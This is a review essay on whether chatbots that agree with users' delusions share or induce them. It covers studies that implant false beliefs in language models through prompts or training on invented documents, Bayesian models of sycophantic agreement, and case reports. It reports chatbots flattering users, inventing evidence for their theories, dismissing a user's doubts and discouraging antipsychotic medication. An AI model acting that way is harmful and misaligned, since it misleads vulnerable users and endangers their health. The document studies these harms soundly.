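A person who believes something will normally rely on it in other reasoning and defend it against objections. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use both as tests of a model's "belief depth". Their third test is whether the model represents the claim internally as it does genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

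Researchers compared several methods, including a persuasive prompt stating that the claim was true and training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. The prompt is closer to what a user does, because it changes the model's input but not its weights.

Both methods got the model to apply most of the claims. To test the cake claim, for instance, the researchers could ask for smart oven software and check which temperature the model used. The methods differed when another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. The prompted model often gave the claim up, whereas the trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics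 problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

The internal measurements were less clear-cut. A standard truth probe classified many of the false claims as true after both prompting and training. A stricter probe still distinguished most of them from real knowledge, missing only the more plausible claims that the model had learned from documents. A model can therefore represent a claim as true by one measure and abandon it a few messages later.

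Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get deeper belief from a prompt alone. They used Qwen3-8B and placed a false fact in a labelled part of its instructions. When the ordinary model went along with the fact, it nearly always mentioned where the fact had come from. Its activations also pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong". (The researchers had to take this reading from text that another version of the model had written, because the ordinary model did not assert the fact as its own.)

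They then trained the model on documents on 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt. When they gave this model a new false fact, it treated the fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. The words for falsity almost disappeared from its activations. But the model still tended to give way when a user pushed back, and did so more than models trained on a single fact.

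Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, which is close to Chalmers's quasi-belief. Their experiment shows that presenting a claim to a model doesn't determine how the model represents it, since the same sentence produced signs of disbelief in one version of the model and almost none in another.

### Three possibilities when a chatbot agrees

When a chatbot endorses a user's delusion, the model may represent the claim as false, represent it as true, or have no stable representation of it.

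| How the model represents the claim | Supporting evidence | Closest human parallel | Could there be two holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As false | Pandey's silenced heads; the two kinds of agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues separated | A carer who humours a patient | No |
| As true | The false facts that Slocum and colleagues trained in; the specially trained model of Sutradhar and Roger | A secondary who takes the inducer's word | Yes, if the representation is belief-like |
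| In no stable way | The two-sided argument that Lampinen and colleagues replayed | An actor who plays both parts | Probably not |

One model could be in all three positions in one evening. It might represent a user's first odd remark as false and agree politely, and an hour later represent the whole theory as true. The chakra experiment makes this sequence plausible. The later state does not do very well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for counting as belief-like. It fails on accuracy for the subject of the conversation, and it fails on uniformity because the same direction sorts general facts correctly and chakra facts backwards. Nobody has shown that it meets the third condition, use. A single false belief would not rule out a belief-like system, since people have false beliefs too. But the evidence for such a system is strongest for plain facts in short exchanges and weakest in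 long, strange conversations.

It is also hard to tell which possibility applies in an actual case. A researcher could put the user's claim to the same model in a new conversation and see whether its reply rejects the claim. If it did, the model might have represented the claim as false throughout the original conversation, or it might have come to represent it as true during that conversation. To tell which, the researcher would have to read the model's activations from the original conversation. Outsiders can do that with open models, but not with ChatGPT.

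### Could a belief that lasts one conversation be a delusion?

If a model sometimes comes to hold a user's theory for as long as the conversation lasts, the two would share a belief. The model's belief may not count as a delusion, though, because a delusion is supposed to be fixed.

To count as a delusion, the quasi-belief would have to survive contrary evidence, which is a bigger obstacle than its short duration. ICD-11's typical minimum is three months, and some people keep a single conversation going for weeks. If Chalmers is right about who holds the quasi-belief, it could even last for its holder's entire existence. But someone who adopts an opinion an hour before he dies also holds it for the rest of his life, and that doesn't make it fixed.

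Beliefs that come from a prompt do badly by that standard because they often collapse when somebody argues against them. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar. When they added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the AI seems to criticise its earlier statements, the model's representations moved part of the way back towards the facts. The tendency that leads a chatbot to accept a user's claim also makes it likely to accept the next person's correction.

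A chatbot may look more stubborn than this in a real conversation, because the only person who could correct it is the user, who believes the theory. A human secondary who lives with the inducer and rarely hears another opinion is in much the same position. To find out whether the chatbot's belief was fixed, someone else would have to join the conversation with good contrary evidence.

The claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into models come much closer to being fixed. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, having the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on them. But these claims differ from delusions in another way, because the model had 40,000 documents supporting them. A student whose textbooks all give the wrong baking temperature is misinformed, not deluded. Researchers also did the training, whereas a user normally can't change a model's weights by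 talking to it.

If a chatbot believes what it says when it agrees, it most resembles the secondary in the imposed type of folie à deux, who drops the belief when separated from the inducer. Starting a new conversation is a kind of separation, although stored memories of the user may make it incomplete. Bell and colleagues would doubt that such a secondary is deluded. Someone who thinks both parties must believe, but only the inducer must be deluded, could still call this folie à deux, with the user as the inducer. The chatbot could be the inducer only if it had the delusion first.

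## Whether a source that does not believe a claim can induce a delusion

People regularly persuade others of things they don't believe themselves, as fraudsters do. If somebody has produced a delusion in another person this way, an inducer does not have to be deluded, and a chatbot's lack of belief would not by itself rule it out as an inducer. The obvious place to look for such a case is the psychiatric literature on gaslighting.

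### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, whose plot Hilton (2021) describes in *From gaslighting to electricity, to gaslighting and social media*. Paul Manningham secretly makes the gaslights in his house flicker and dim. When his wife Bella mentions it, he tells her she is imagining things. He wants to convince her that she is mad and belongs in an asylum. He doesn't believe what he tells her, since he adjusts the lights himself.

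Two British psychiatrists, Russell Barton and Tony Whitehead, introduced the "gas-light phenomenon" to doctors in the *Lancet* in 1969. Dickson, Ireland and Birch (2023) summarise their cases in *Gaslighting and its application to interpersonal violence*. Two men went into hospital accused of violence, which both denied, and the staff found mild depression and anxiety but no violent tendencies. Their wives were having affairs. When one husband confronted his wife, she told him not to be silly and said he was a drunk who should be "locked away". In another case, a nursing home administrator secretly gave laxatives to an elderly female resident, who ended up in a psychiatric hospital.

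The wives can't have believed their own denials, but they did not give their husbands a delusion. The man who suspected an affair was right. The false belief in these cases was that a sane person was ill or dangerous, and the doctors were the ones at risk of believing it. *The gaslight syndrome* (1982) describes marriages in which one partner likewise tries to get rid of the other by having them declared insane.

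Paul Manningham, by contrast, aims his lies at Bella herself. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* describes a real husband who routinely cheated during a twelve-year marriage and called his wife "crazy" and "paranoid" when she produced the evidence. Treatment like this can make people doubt their own judgement. Dickson and colleagues quote a man who said that abuse had left him "not trusting my own memory". Such self-doubt is nearly the opposite of a delusion, in which a person is too sure of something false.

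Seattle Anxiety, a therapy practice, mentions a 2022 British court case in which a man falsely convinced his partner that she had bipolar disorder. If he knew she didn't have it, he induced a belief he did not share. But her belief may not have been a delusion, since anyone might trust a partner about an illness that is hard to recognise in oneself, and a psychiatrist could presumably have corrected her.

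The reports that come closest to an induced delusion are by C. G. Smith and K. Sinanan (*British Journal of Psychiatry*, 1972). According to Dickson and colleagues, these reports describe women who entered psychiatric care with psychosis or severe depression caused entirely by their husbands' covert manipulation. One husband tried to convince his wife that she was mad, and the staff concluded that he "was trying to induce illness in his wife". But in a letter to the journal, the Toronto psychiatrist Milo Tyndel (1973) understood the phenomenon differently, as one in which the mental illness "exists only in the reports" of someone who wants to be rid of the supposed patient.

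If Tyndel is right, the wives had no delusions. If Dickson and colleagues are right, some of them were psychotic, but their delusions need not have matched what their husbands told them. A man who torments his wife might drive her into an illness in which she believes the neighbours are poisoning her, even though he never suggested the idea to her.

In 1987, Cawthra, O'Brien and Hassanyeh called a variant of the gaslight phenomenon "imposed psychosis", a phrase that makes gaslighting sound like Gralnick's imposed type of folie à deux. The usual distinction is that Gralnick's inducer believes the story and a gaslighter does not, but even that is uncertain. Dickson and colleagues cite the philosopher Kate Abramson's suggestion that some gaslighters are anxious people who cannot bear disagreement and may not realise that they are manipulating anyone.

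### A mother who went along with it

Shinkarenko and Perelroyzen (2006) describe a better case, from a family in which nobody was plotting, in their letter *Facilitation in Inducing Folie a Deux Through Healthy Precipitator*. Mr G, who was 23 and had no psychiatric history, came to believe that his brother-in-law was a Mafia leader who planned to murder him. He also heard voices telling him to kill himself. His sister, with whom he had been in close contact, had developed similar symptoms before he did.

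Their mother did not believe any of it, but she supported her daughter unconditionally and even checked the daughter's house for surveillance equipment. An uncle had killed himself some years earlier, and she feared that her daughter would do the same if anyone confronted her. Mr G's symptoms began when he realised that his mother fully supported his sister. On the ward, he got worse after his mother's visits, and after one of them he tried to strangle himself. The doctors then explained her influence to the mother, and she told him outright that the delusions were false. He improved rapidly, and after six sessions of family therapy he was free of psychosis.

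The voices and the suicide attempt make it hard to argue that Mr G had merely adopted a strange belief. The evidence for his mother's role is unusually strong for a single case, because his condition worsened and improved with changes in her behaviour. He was taking diazepam, but it is a sedative, not an antipsychotic, so it is unlikely to explain his recovery. Therapy might explain it, or the psychosis might have cleared up on its own, as some acute psychoses do within weeks.

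However, the mother's daughter was also a source. She believed the story, and Mr G presumably got it from her. Shinkarenko and Perelroyzen treat the daughter as the inducer and the mother as someone who strengthened her influence. But a person can help cause a delusion without originating it, and the mother seems to have done so without believing it. Mr G could see only what she did, and searching a house for microphones made her look like a believer. Her apparent belief may have influenced him more than what she actually believed.

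Under hypnosis, people can take up a delusional idea that the hypnotist does not believe. Amanda Barnier, Robyn Langdon and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had used hypnosis to give healthy volunteers a temporary version of a known delusion, in which people take their own reflection for a stranger. Many of the highly hypnotisable volunteers kept to the idea when the experimenters challenged it. But the effect is more a model of a delusion than an example of one, because these volunteers had agreed to follow suggestions and the hypnotist could end it by cancelling the suggestion.

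Sharing and inducing can therefore be set against each other, with a case for each combination:

| | The source helped to cause the delusion | The source did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The source has the delusion too | The London mother and her son, if he was deluded | Two of the Los Angeles patients who each believed that someone had hacked their devices, if neither had influenced the other |
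| The source does not have it | Mr G's mother, in part; open for a source acting alone | A relative who lives with a deluded person and never goes along with the delusion |

A chatbot that believed nothing would belong in the open half of the bottom-left cell if the delusion began in its replies. A chatbot that went along with a delusion the user already had would be closer to Mr G's mother, although she influenced her son by supporting somebody else.

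### The teacher who does not believe the lesson

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about knowledge. On a common view, a speaker can't give a listener knowledge that the speaker lacks, just as someone in a line of people passing buckets of water can't pass on a full bucket without having one. Since knowing something involves believing it, this view implies that a speaker who doesn't believe a claim can't pass on knowledge of it.

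Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is an imaginary creationist teacher, Stella, who rejects evolution on religious grounds. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution, and she thinks teachers have a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she consults good books, prepares accurate notes, and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey argues that they now know this, although their teacher neither knows nor believes it. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she concludes that listeners learn from what speakers say, and that the statement must be reliable but the speaker need not believe it.

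One reply is that Stella only passed on knowledge from the biologists whose work she consulted, who did believe in evolution. Someone who thinks an inducer must be deluded could likewise say that Mr G's mother only helped to pass on her daughter's delusion. This reply is harder to apply to a chatbot. Its training text includes the writing of sincere believers in chakras, but if it invents a reason why a user's neighbours have been moving his bins, the idea may not have come from any earlier believer.

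Liars often give listeners beliefs that they do not hold themselves. If Lackey is right that Stella's pupils know about *Homo erectus*, Stella has done the same, because the children could not know this without believing what she said. It is harder to say whether such a speaker can also produce the other features of a delusion. Whether the children know something depends partly on how reliable Stella's statements are, but whether a belief is a delusion depends on how the person treats it afterwards. Stella's class would presumably change their minds if next year's teacher and textbooks contradicted her.

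The resistance to evidence could come from the listener, as Langdon suggests it does in secondaries, or from continued contact with the source. Somebody who answers each doubt as it arises can keep a belief going for a long time, and may do so for reasons other than conviction. Mr G's mother was afraid of a suicide. A sycophantic chatbot could have the same effect on a user because its training has made agreement more likely.

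A deluded inducer still has the advantage of having no pretence to keep up, so she is less likely to say something that casts doubt on the claim. If Stella's pupils found out that she rejected evolution, some of them might start to doubt the lesson, and Mr G recovered after his mother said what she really thought. A chatbot's disclaimers ought to raise doubts in the same way, but a user can also take the disclaimer itself to be the pretence, as Brosnahan and Lipińska's example of the "restricted" companion suggests.

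### What agreement is worth

The speaker's beliefs are also missing from the standard arithmetic of changing one's mind. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that an idea is true after someone has agreed with it:

- new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her, or odds of 1 to 9. She describes her suspicion to a chatbot and it agrees. She treats its agreement as three times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't, so her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If it agrees again, they become 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third agreement makes them 27 to 9, or 75%.

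If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not there was a plot, the two chances are equal and the fraction is 1, so she should have stayed at 10% however many times it agreed.

The calculation does not include what the chatbot believes. A speaker's belief can matter indirectly, because someone who forms opinions carefully and reports them honestly is more likely to agree with an idea if it is true. But sincere agreement from someone who forms opinions carelessly is no better evidence than flattery. The London mother became sincerely convinced that there were chemicals in her flat, although there were none. Her son should have given her conviction very little weight, for the same reason that the woman should discount the chatbot's agreement.

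Few sources agree with everything. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 60% of false ones. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that a suspicion is true by 1.5, so three agreements justify a rise from 10% to 27%, far below 75%. If the later replies agree only because the first one is in the transcript, only the first agreement counts, and she should stop at 14%. An objection from this chatbot would be much stronger evidence, since it objects to 40% of false suspicions but only 10% of true ones. A single objection should take her from 10% to below 3%.

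### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this kind of reasoning to a whole conversation. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts at 50%. In the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current confidence.
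2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

In an impartial reply, the chatbot picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The share of sycophantic replies, called π, can be anything from 0 to 1. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50–70% for leading language models.

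The chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulate only supports what the user said last. It doesn't need an opinion about vaccines to do this, and it isn't trying to convince her either way. Chandra and colleagues do not assume that it knows the answer.

In the basic version, the user takes every reply to be impartial, so each reply that favours the false claim multiplies her odds on that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more replies for the false claim than against it, she is over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

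The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the user hardly ever became 99% sure of the false claim. The rate at which she did was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where the first opinion she happened to state determined whether she moved toward the false claim or away from it. A chatbot that made random claims misled fewer users. This comparison separates the effect of sycophancy from that of inaccuracy, because random claims don't feed the user's own opinion back to her.

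Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the chatbot has two true items to choose from, each with a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, a random choice will support the claim 40% of the time. If it instead prefers whatever suits a user who has just endorsed the claim, it can support the claim whenever at least one of the items does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She then hears only true statements, but most of them favour the false claim.

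In the basic version, the "ideal" user of the title follows Bayes' rule perfectly but is wrong about the chatbot, like the woman who counted each agreement as a factor of three. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often, and she did far better. Her rate of false certainty was still above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards, because heavy flattery is easy to notice. A chatbot limited to true statements misled her more than one that made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

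Somebody who starts at 50% and correctly understands how a source behaves has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the better-informed user in this model, the limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, so the rate at one particular level could be higher. The very large effects therefore depend on a user who misjudges the chatbot. Many real users do, but this dependence makes the result less surprising than the paper's title suggests.

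In the model, "delusional" also means confident in a false claim, which is only part of what psychiatrists mean by it. Twelve more replies pointing the other way would return the simulated user to about 50% confidence. She always yields to contrary evidence, so by the manual's definition she cannot have a delusion. She may appear to have one, because a chatbot that supports her latest opinion rarely gives her contrary evidence. The model explains how someone could reach a delusional idea without reasoning badly, but not why they would cling to it after hearing good arguments against it.

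### Experiments on people

Researchers can test whether persuasion requires belief by telling a language model which side to argue. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports 2026 experiments that did this with conspiracy theories participants were unsure about. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The model can't have believed both sides, so at least some of the persuasion came from arguments it did not believe.

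The change can last, at least when the model argues against a conspiracy theory. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people had a short conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories about events that were still developing. Both studies are about reducing false beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can produce them.

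A model told to argue a case behaves more like a lawyer than like the chatbots in the reported cases, which mostly followed the user's lead. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effect of agreement in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), in which people discussed political topics with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one had the opposite effect. People also tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased. Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in attitudes mainly to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation. This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

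*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) measured the effect on a problem with a right answer. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. One version of the chatbot gave feedback that fitted the participant's current guess, another gave feedback chosen to challenge it, and a third was an ordinary GPT model with no special instructions. The ordinary model hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as the version told to confirm guesses. When participants saw an unbiased sample of examples, they found the rule about five times as often. A number puzzle has little in common with a fear of persecution, but it lets researchers check that growing confidence was a mistake, which they can't easily do with political opinions.

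Quarrels are closer to the subject matter of many delusions because they involve other people's motives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people read about a conflict and then read a reply that either took the user's side or reflected what most people would think. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who heard from the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

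### From an opinion to a delusion

These experiments make it very plausible that a source can strengthen a false belief without holding it. They don't establish that such a source can produce a delusion, because none of them produced one. Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme and how certain people's attitudes were, and someone can become more certain of a political opinion and still be able to change it.

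The conspiracy experiments directly tested resistance to correction. People whose belief had risen had a second conversation in which the model corrected what it had told them, and the increase disappeared. So the new beliefs lacked the resistance to correction that the diagnostic manual treats as essential to a delusion. But the correction came soon afterwards and from a similar source, and a belief that someone had lived with for months might have been harder to change.

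Conspiracy theories also differ from most delusions in that they concern public events and usually have many other believers, so a participant who moves towards one is joining an existing group. Mr G, by contrast, believed that his brother-in-law was going to murder him. Evidence about public events is easier to find than evidence about a relative's intentions, so an experimenter correcting a belief about them can more easily say what is true.

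Averages may hide the people most seriously affected. If one person in a thousand became psychotic in response to a sycophantic chatbot, we would expect a study of 1,604 people to include one or two of them, and they would hardly affect the mean. Many studies would miss them, especially if people with a psychiatric history were less likely to take part or if symptoms took weeks to appear.

No ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to give volunteers a lasting delusion, but researchers could run a milder one. People would discuss a harmless false idea with either an agreeable or an impartial chatbot for several weeks, and then both groups would see the same strong evidence against it. If the group with the agreeable chatbot gave up the idea more slowly, that would be evidence that a source can induce resistance to correction as well as belief.

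## Whether chatbot replies changed users' beliefs in recorded conversations

Some people who became deluded while using a chatbot have donated their transcripts to research. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used such transcripts in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to test bidirectional belief amplification, the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues had tested only on simulated users. Doctors have also described individual patients, and researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched hospital records for similar cases.

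### Nineteen people's chat logs

Mehta and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The logs contained 390,447 messages. Ten of the 19 mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight.

There were too many messages to read by hand, so a language model labelled each one according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A message counted if it seemed to express real belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, metaphors and fiction did not count. By this measure, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

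The labels contain a lot of errors. Three people checked a sample and, by majority vote, rejected about a third of the user messages that the model had labelled delusional, and a quarter of the chatbot messages. They agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.53 for user messages and 0.60 for chatbot messages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Four kinds of influence

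A delusional message could make later ones more likely in four ways. A user's message could affect the chatbot's later replies or the user's own later messages, and a chatbot's reply could affect the user's later messages or its own later replies. Mehta and colleagues kept a running total for each of these pathways. Every delusional message adds 1 to the total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the affected party writes something:

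- new total = (old total + new delusional messages) × e^(−λ)
- log odds that the next message is delusional = baseline + β × total from the other party + β × total from the same party

Each pathway has its own λ, which sets how fast its influence fades, and its own β, which sets how strong that influence is. The half-life is the number of turns in which the influence falls by half.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log odds |
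|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The gap between 5.68 and 1.25 overstates users' influence, because the equation reduces each influence once before it first takes effect. For a typical participant at the start of a conversation, a delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

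The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but both have half-lives shorter than one turn. By the third turn the chatbot's influence is the larger of the two, though both are small by then. Over all later turns combined, a single delusional message has more effect when the user sends it than when the chatbot does. The chatbots' average influence on users is higher than the reverse (0.38 against 0.24), largely because chatbots sent delusional messages almost twice as often. The margins of error for those two averages overlap.

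The chatbot's influence on itself is by far the largest. An average of 1.09 means that the odds of a delusional reply roughly tripled, and for about a quarter of chatbot messages the odds were at least seven times higher. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. One would expect this of a system that takes its own earlier replies as input when generating the next.

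But a chatbot doesn't have to continue a conversation as it began. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took short stretches of such logs in which the chatbot had behaved badly and had other models write the replies instead. The original replies contained delusional content, which in their scoring includes claims to be sentient, 86.2% of the time. The rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.4, although both could read the original chatbot's earlier messages. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked bad stretches and a second attempt would look better on average. Each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the earlier replies had been delusional.

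### Did the chatbots influence the users?

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots only echoed people who would have become just as deluded without them. They fitted a second model with no influence from chatbot to user and compared how well the two models predicted the labels. The full model did better (χ² = 2988.49, 3 degrees of freedom). The three degrees of freedom are the parameters the simpler model lacks: the average strength of the chatbot's influence on users, how much that strength varies between people, and how fast the influence fades. If chatbots had no such influence, a χ² value above about 16 would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

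So chance is not a plausible explanation, but the figure is large mostly because there were so many messages. Knowing what the chatbot had said improved predictions of the user's next message only slightly. Across the 180,921 messages that users sent, the full model gave the correct label about 0.8% more probability on average.

A chatbot's replies can help predict a user's next message even if they have no effect on it. Suppose a user hasn't slept for two nights and writes delusional messages all evening, while the chatbot echoes them. The replies help predict the next message because they reflect the user's state that evening. The model adjusts for how often each person endorses delusions overall and for that person's recent messages, but its running totals reset to zero with each new conversation, even though a delusion carries over. If a user is much more deluded in May than in March,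 the model can account for this only through the messages in the current conversation, and half of the recorded conversations had about 14 messages or fewer.

Labelling errors could have a similar effect. If the labelling model misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's reply repeating the delusion, the user's next delusional message will look like a response to the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the labels are correct.

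Despite these problems, this is better evidence about users than the simulation, because the users were real. The result is what we would expect if chatbots influence users, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as an illness that was already getting worse.

The sample is also a limitation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied what appear to be the same 19 people and excluded any log that showed no sign of delusions, so they had no comparison group of people who received similar replies and stayed well. Two of the 19 supplied almost half the messages. The group was severely affected, and one member died by suicide.

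### Who introduced the ideas

The statistical model can't show where a delusion came from, but Moore and colleagues also read samples of every log and briefly summarized each one. In some logs, the chatbot supplied the central idea. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot responded with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together.

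Other users introduced the ideas themselves. One gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence, and another proposed inventions, which the chatbot encouraged.

Several logs don't fit either description because they began as fiction. One user who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play her. Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and came to identify the chatbot with a mystical being from the texts. Nobody asserted anything false at the start, so it is hard to say who introduced the delusion. In the screenplay case, the user may have supplied a character for the chatbot to voice, and the belief that she was real came later.

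The logs also provide some evidence that the relationship matters. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. But this may only be because people who are already attached to a chatbot both say so and keep talking.

### What the logs can tell someone who requires two believers

These results don't show that the chatbots believed anything, so they can't establish a shared delusion if that requires two believers. The labels describe what each party wrote, so Mehta and colleagues' model would produce the same numbers whether the chatbots believed everything they wrote or none of it. The researchers say that the chatbot labels do not describe an internal state, but they are less careful elsewhere, writing that some conversations developed into "authentic delusional belief for both the human and chatbot".

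The labels don't establish that the users or the chatbots believed anything. For at least some of the users there is other evidence, because journalists had investigated and confirmed the events behind several logs, but nobody has comparable evidence about the chatbots.

One argument for requiring two believers is that a source without conviction might drop the story too easily. In these results, the chatbots on average kept to the story about as well as the users did. For both, a delusional message's influence on its sender's later messages had a half-life of about two and a half turns.

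A chatbot can easily keep to a story that the user wants to hear, so a better test is how it responds when the user objects. Mehta and colleagues did not model refusals or corrections. In one log that Moore and colleagues summarise, a user who had been discussing AI sentience cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The London mother did much the same when she decided that her neighbours had changed their tactics. One log doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot can defend a delusion against the user's own doubts, whether or not it believes anything.

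### Two patients and their transcripts

Chat logs leave out much that a doctor would ask about, such as drugs, sleep and family history. *You're Not Crazy*, the report on the woman who thought she could talk to her dead brother, includes both her chat logs and her medical history. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a run of on-call work left her 36 hours short of sleep, she started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

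So the idea was hers, and over another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

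The chatbot gave her reasons to think her hope could come true. Sleep loss, the stimulant, a history of depression and what she called a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking" could also have contributed. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept a total of about five hours in six nights. During that week he talked to ChatGPT at length, for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

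In his transcript, he raised one grand idea after another and the chatbot agreed. He asked whether he had created a parallel universe, and it replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". But it also sensibly told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

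The chatbot also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He refused it and cited the chatbot's advice as a reason. This is more direct evidence of influence than anything in his delusions, because the advice concerned a particular decision and he said it had affected him. He might have refused anyway, since many people with mania refuse medication. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

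### Separating the user from the chatbot

The separation test that doctors use on human pairs should be easier to run with a chatbot, which needs no treatment and can't object. Two more reports describe attempts at this. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the treatment of a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked it about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

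| Patient | Contact with the chatbot | What else changed | The delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 26, first episode | Probably interrupted by a week in hospital | She took antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant | Cleared within the week |
| The same woman, three months later | She had gone back to ChatGPT | She had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep again | Returned |
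| Man in his thirties | Hospital staff barred him from ChatGPT | He took olanzapine, slept and stopped using drugs | Faded over several weeks |
| Man of 19 | He agreed to brief, supervised use only | He had a long-acting antipsychotic by injection and joined a support group | Weakened over about three months |
| Girl of 13 | Her parents confiscated her phone | She took olanzapine and probably got over a viral infection | Cleared over three weeks |

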